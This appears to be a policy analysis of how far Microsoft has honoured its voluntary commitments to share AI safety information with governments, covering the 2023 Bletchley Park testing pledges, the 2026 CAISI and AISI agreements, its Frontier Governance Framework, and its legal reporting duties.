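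Some of the guidance isn't public. The FMF used information from the private exchange to develop practice documents and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. These are the most specific products of the agreement that the FMF has disclosed. In February 2026, it said it aimed to share more about them later in the year.

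Microsoft says it worked with other FMF members on best practices for biosecurity, cybersecurity and harmful AI behaviour, but it doesn't identify which parts it wrote. It also helped fund the AI Safety Fund, which FMF's founders and several philanthropists launched in 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research. Microsoft has since supported FMF grants for laboratory experiments on biological risks and safeguards.

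Microsoft's other example in October 2023 was the Partnership on AI's draft deployment guidance, which was already open for public comment. Microsoft did not promise to follow the guidance. The company has continued to work with the Partnership, contributing to a September 2025 report on detecting failures in AI agents as they happen.

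## Information and model access for governments

The reporting section of Microsoft's October 2023 policy had only one sentence about governments, which covered documents that regulators could read. A week after publishing the policy, Microsoft took part in a summit session on a much bigger request, which was to let governments test AI models before release.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

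On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met leaders of the main AI companies. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement as chair of the session, names Microsoft among the participants who "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. The tests would cover risks to national security, safety and society, and would take place before and after deployment.

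Governments accepted a role in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model would be available. For Microsoft's models, this role falls first to the US government, and the UK might see only the American results.

Most of the statement lists things that the participants acknowledged or hoped to do. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is firmer, reporting that countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. In a weaker later passage, the companies agree to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing", which a company could do by hiring a private firm.

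The UK also welcomed commitments from companies at the summit to let AISI test their frontier models before deployment, and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one. The summary doesn't name the companies. Microsoft attended, so it is presumably included, but there is no commitment in its own words to hold it to.

Some participants wanted governments to test models early in training as well. The summit left that idea for later meetings.

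Even interpreted cautiously, this goes well beyond the reporting section, because testing an unreleased model is very different from reading a white paper. The UK also expected to start soon, as AISI's first milestone was to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

### Thirty months to a formal agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements with the US government. They signed in August 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk, with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Microsoft announced agreements with both CAISI and AISI on 5 May 2026, 30 months after the summit and about 20 months after OpenAI's agreement.

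The delay matters less for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells. If government testers examined one before OpenAI released it, they examined essentially the same model that Microsoft then offered on Azure. It is unclear which OpenAI models they examined. OpenAI's agreement might not cover Microsoft's additions, such as content filters, or a product like Copilot that can read a company's emails.

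It also would not cover models that Microsoft trained itself. This gap grew in the second half of 2025, when Microsoft opened MAI-1-preview to public testing and launched MAI-Image-1. Microsoft therefore has a reasonable excuse for the first part of the 30 months, when it depended on OpenAI for its frontier models, but a weaker one for the last nine months.

Microsoft may have given governments informal access before May 2026. It called its partnerships with the two governments "new and expanded", which suggests some earlier cooperation, but it did not describe any earlier test of its models.

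### Three accounts of the May 2026 agreements

CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements "enable" the government to evaluate developers' models before and after release. Google DeepMind and xAI signed at the same time as Microsoft.

NIST also says that developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the model can do and not only what it refuses to do. Evaluators can come from across the government, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

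All of this describes CAISI's agreements in general. NIST doesn't say what Microsoft has to provide, and an agreement that "enables" testing before release doesn't necessarily require it for every model.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* is vaguer about timing. Microsoft writes of "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" but never says the testing will happen before release. Most of the detail is about research. Microsoft and NIST will develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, which looks for ways to misuse a system or make it fail. Microsoft also promises to "share what we learn", which might mean test results or only general lessons about method.

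The British announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, is the shortest. In it, the AI Security Institute (renamed in 2025) lists methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and research on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. The announcement doesn't mention access to Microsoft's models or testing before release, which is surprising because the UK had welcomed commitments to such testing in 2023.

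None of the three announcements names a model, says how long before release the testers would get it, or promises to publish the results.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says that its memorandum of understanding with CAISI and its "Collaboration Agreement" with AISI both exist to facilitate outside evaluations of its models and systems. By this account, the British agreement covers testing. A separate research agreement with NIST covers methods for measuring how well AI systems resist jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and whether they follow safety instructions when the stakes are high.

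Microsoft has also signed memoranda with Australia and Singapore. The Australian memorandum covers research on problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The one with Singapore includes "trusted access to frontier models" as a research topic, not as a promise.

### Has a government tested a Microsoft model?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST doesn't name the models. It gave the figure on the day it announced the new agreements, so the total probably includes few, if any, tests under Microsoft's agreement.

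The 2026 transparency report provides better evidence. In it, Microsoft says that over the past year it worked with "eight firms and government research institutes" that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This suggests at least one government institute helped assess Microsoft's technology. But Microsoft doesn't separate the institutes from the firms, name the models or say whether the work took place before release.

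MAI-Thinking-1 would have been an obvious first model to test under the agreements. Microsoft gave it to selected customers on 2 June 2026, four weeks after announcing the agreements, and opened the public preview in August. The transparency report's account of the release describes both stages but does not mention a government test. The model's technical report credits the company's AI Red Team and unnamed vendors, and excludes structured tests of dangerous capabilities from its scope. CAISI could have run such tests, since it specialises in national security risks and often works with models whose safeguards are off.

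Four weeks may have been too short to arrange a test before the private preview, but Microsoft had another ten weeks before the public one. Microsoft's own argument for the agreements also suggests that private vendors are a poor substitute for government institutes. In its May announcement, it wrote that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", because institutes such as CAISI and AISI have expertise that nobody else has.

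Microsoft has since released more models, including those in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026). It is unclear whether a government tested any of them. As of December 2026, no government evaluation of a Microsoft model appears to have been published.

Tests may still have taken place. Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret, especially when the testers have removed a model's safeguards or worked with classified information. But an attacker would gain very little from knowing the name of the model and the month of the test. Microsoft could add both to its model cards so that readers could see whether the agreements have led to any testing.

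### What Microsoft's frontier framework says about reporting

In May 2024, Microsoft and 15 other AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises backed by several governments. Microsoft followed up in February 2025 by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy for its most capable models.

The framework works in two steps:

1. Microsoft runs an early-warning check on its most advanced models, using benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning.
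2. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft assesses specific dangers in more depth and rates each one low, medium, high or critical. The 2025 version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

A model with a high or critical rating needs further review and safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't achieve that.

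Microsoft runs the early-warning check during the first phase of training, after that phase and before deployment. The UK list suggested giving governments results from similar points in training. Microsoft therefore has a process for producing much of this information, but under the framework the documentation goes to its executives, who decide whether to release the model. In the 2025 version, Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities and risk rating, but makes no promise to report to governments.

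The 2026 revision, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds that Microsoft will report information about high-risk capabilities when regulation requires it, and otherwise "as appropriate" for managing the risks. After a serious incident, Microsoft will also send reports to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate". This is progress because regulators are now included as recipients of information about specific risks and incidents. But "as appropriate" lets Microsoft decide wherever the law doesn't, and the framework sets no deadlines.

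Other changes affect how much there would be to report. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, though it has not yet set risk levels for either. It also added another early-warning check after the final phase of training. However, it now repeats the in-depth assessment only when the deployed model's risk profile changes materially, rather than at least every six months.

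### The Hiroshima report and incidents

Microsoft has also filled in a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 governments, in which companies describe how they assess risks, protect their systems and govern AI. The OECD published Microsoft's answers in April 2025 as the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. The report covers much of the company-wide information that the UK list suggested sending to the authorities but, as a public document, contains nothing confidential.

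In response to a question about how it shares the results of its risk evaluations with others, including governments, Microsoft says its public documents, such as technical reports and Transparency Notes, are the "primary way" it does so. This is close to its position in October 2023, when it pointed regulators to a white paper.

In another answer, Microsoft writes, "When required, Microsoft discloses incidents to appropriate government agencies." It then adds that it shares common threats and research with other AI developers "when appropriate". On this wording, Microsoft uses its own judgement about warning competitors but tells governments about incidents only when it has to. The 2026 framework goes slightly further by allowing for reports to regulators that no law requires.

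Microsoft publishes some information about incidents. It told the OECD that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved people trying to misuse its products or get round their security, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. In 2025, more than 600 of the reports sent to its Security Response Center became full AI safety or security cases, according to its latest transparency report. Microsoft breaks these cases down by type but doesn't say whether it reported any to a government.

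### Threat information

In commitment 7, from July 2023, Microsoft promised to join an exchange between companies and public bodies on threats to highly capable models.

The best evidence on information sharing with governments concerns criminal misuse of AI. Microsoft found that an international group was using stolen customer credentials to break into AI services, altering what the services could do and reselling the access. It won a court order in Virginia that let it seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 it named four of the developers. Microsoft also told the OECD that it was leading a project on criminal misuse of AI with the US Secret Service and Germany's federal police, funded by Europol.

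The agreement with CAISI comes closer to the subject of commitment 7, since part of the research builds on Microsoft's tools for detecting tampered models. NIST says its agreements with developers also support information-sharing. Microsoft clearly works with public bodies on threats to AI systems, but a joint research project is not the kind of exchange it described in 2023, through which many organisations would quickly warn each other about new threats. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has joined such an exchange.

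### Legal duties

Voluntary promises matter less where a law already requires a company to report. Microsoft's 2026 framework lists three such laws, from the EU, California and New York, and applies the early-warning check to any model covered by their rules for frontier models. The 2025 version used Microsoft's own criteria, applying the check to models that the company expected to have frontier capabilities or that had used more than 10^26 computing operations in the first phase of training.

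The EU AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has crossed or will cross that threshold. The developer must also report serious incidents involving such a model. California's law requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

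It is unclear whether any Microsoft model has crossed either threshold. For OpenAI models that Microsoft sells unchanged, these duties fall mainly on OpenAI. They could fall on Microsoft if it heavily retrained such a model, and its framework covers cases where the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Microsoft has other legal duties, but they mostly result in public documents, such as the model card and data summary for MAI-Image-1. Governments learn no more from these documents than anyone else does.

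### The UK's three stages and the licensing question

The UK list suggested that developers report to the government at three stages. The table compares those suggestions with what Microsoft is publicly known to have done.

| Stage | What the government would receive | Public record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A description of the model and data, the planned computing power and a safety argument | No public evidence |
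| During training | Evaluation results at each checkpoint | No public evidence; Microsoft's framework provides for internal checks |
| At deployment | A full account of the model, its risks and its safeguards | Public model cards, and testing agreements since May 2026; no public evidence of a fuller account for governments |

Microsoft may have sent governments reports that outsiders don't know about. But it never promised to report at any of these stages, so an empty row shows a gap in its commitments rather than a broken promise.

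The first row is the most awkward for Microsoft because in 2023 it supported a licensing regime that would require developers to give advance notice of large training runs. Microsoft could have given such notice voluntarily, but there is no sign that it did.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft still supports licensing. Its 2026 transparency report doesn't repeat the proposal. The report describes a concern that "overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation and adoption", and an opposite concern that gaps in regulation could undermine trust. It emphasises shared standards and rules that are compatible across countries. This is a noticeable change of emphasis from 2023, because licensing is a highly prescriptive form of regulation.

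The EU has introduced part of what Microsoft asked for. A developer that knows in advance that a training run will cross the EU's threshold has to tell the Commission before the run finishes, but it doesn't need a licence to go ahead.
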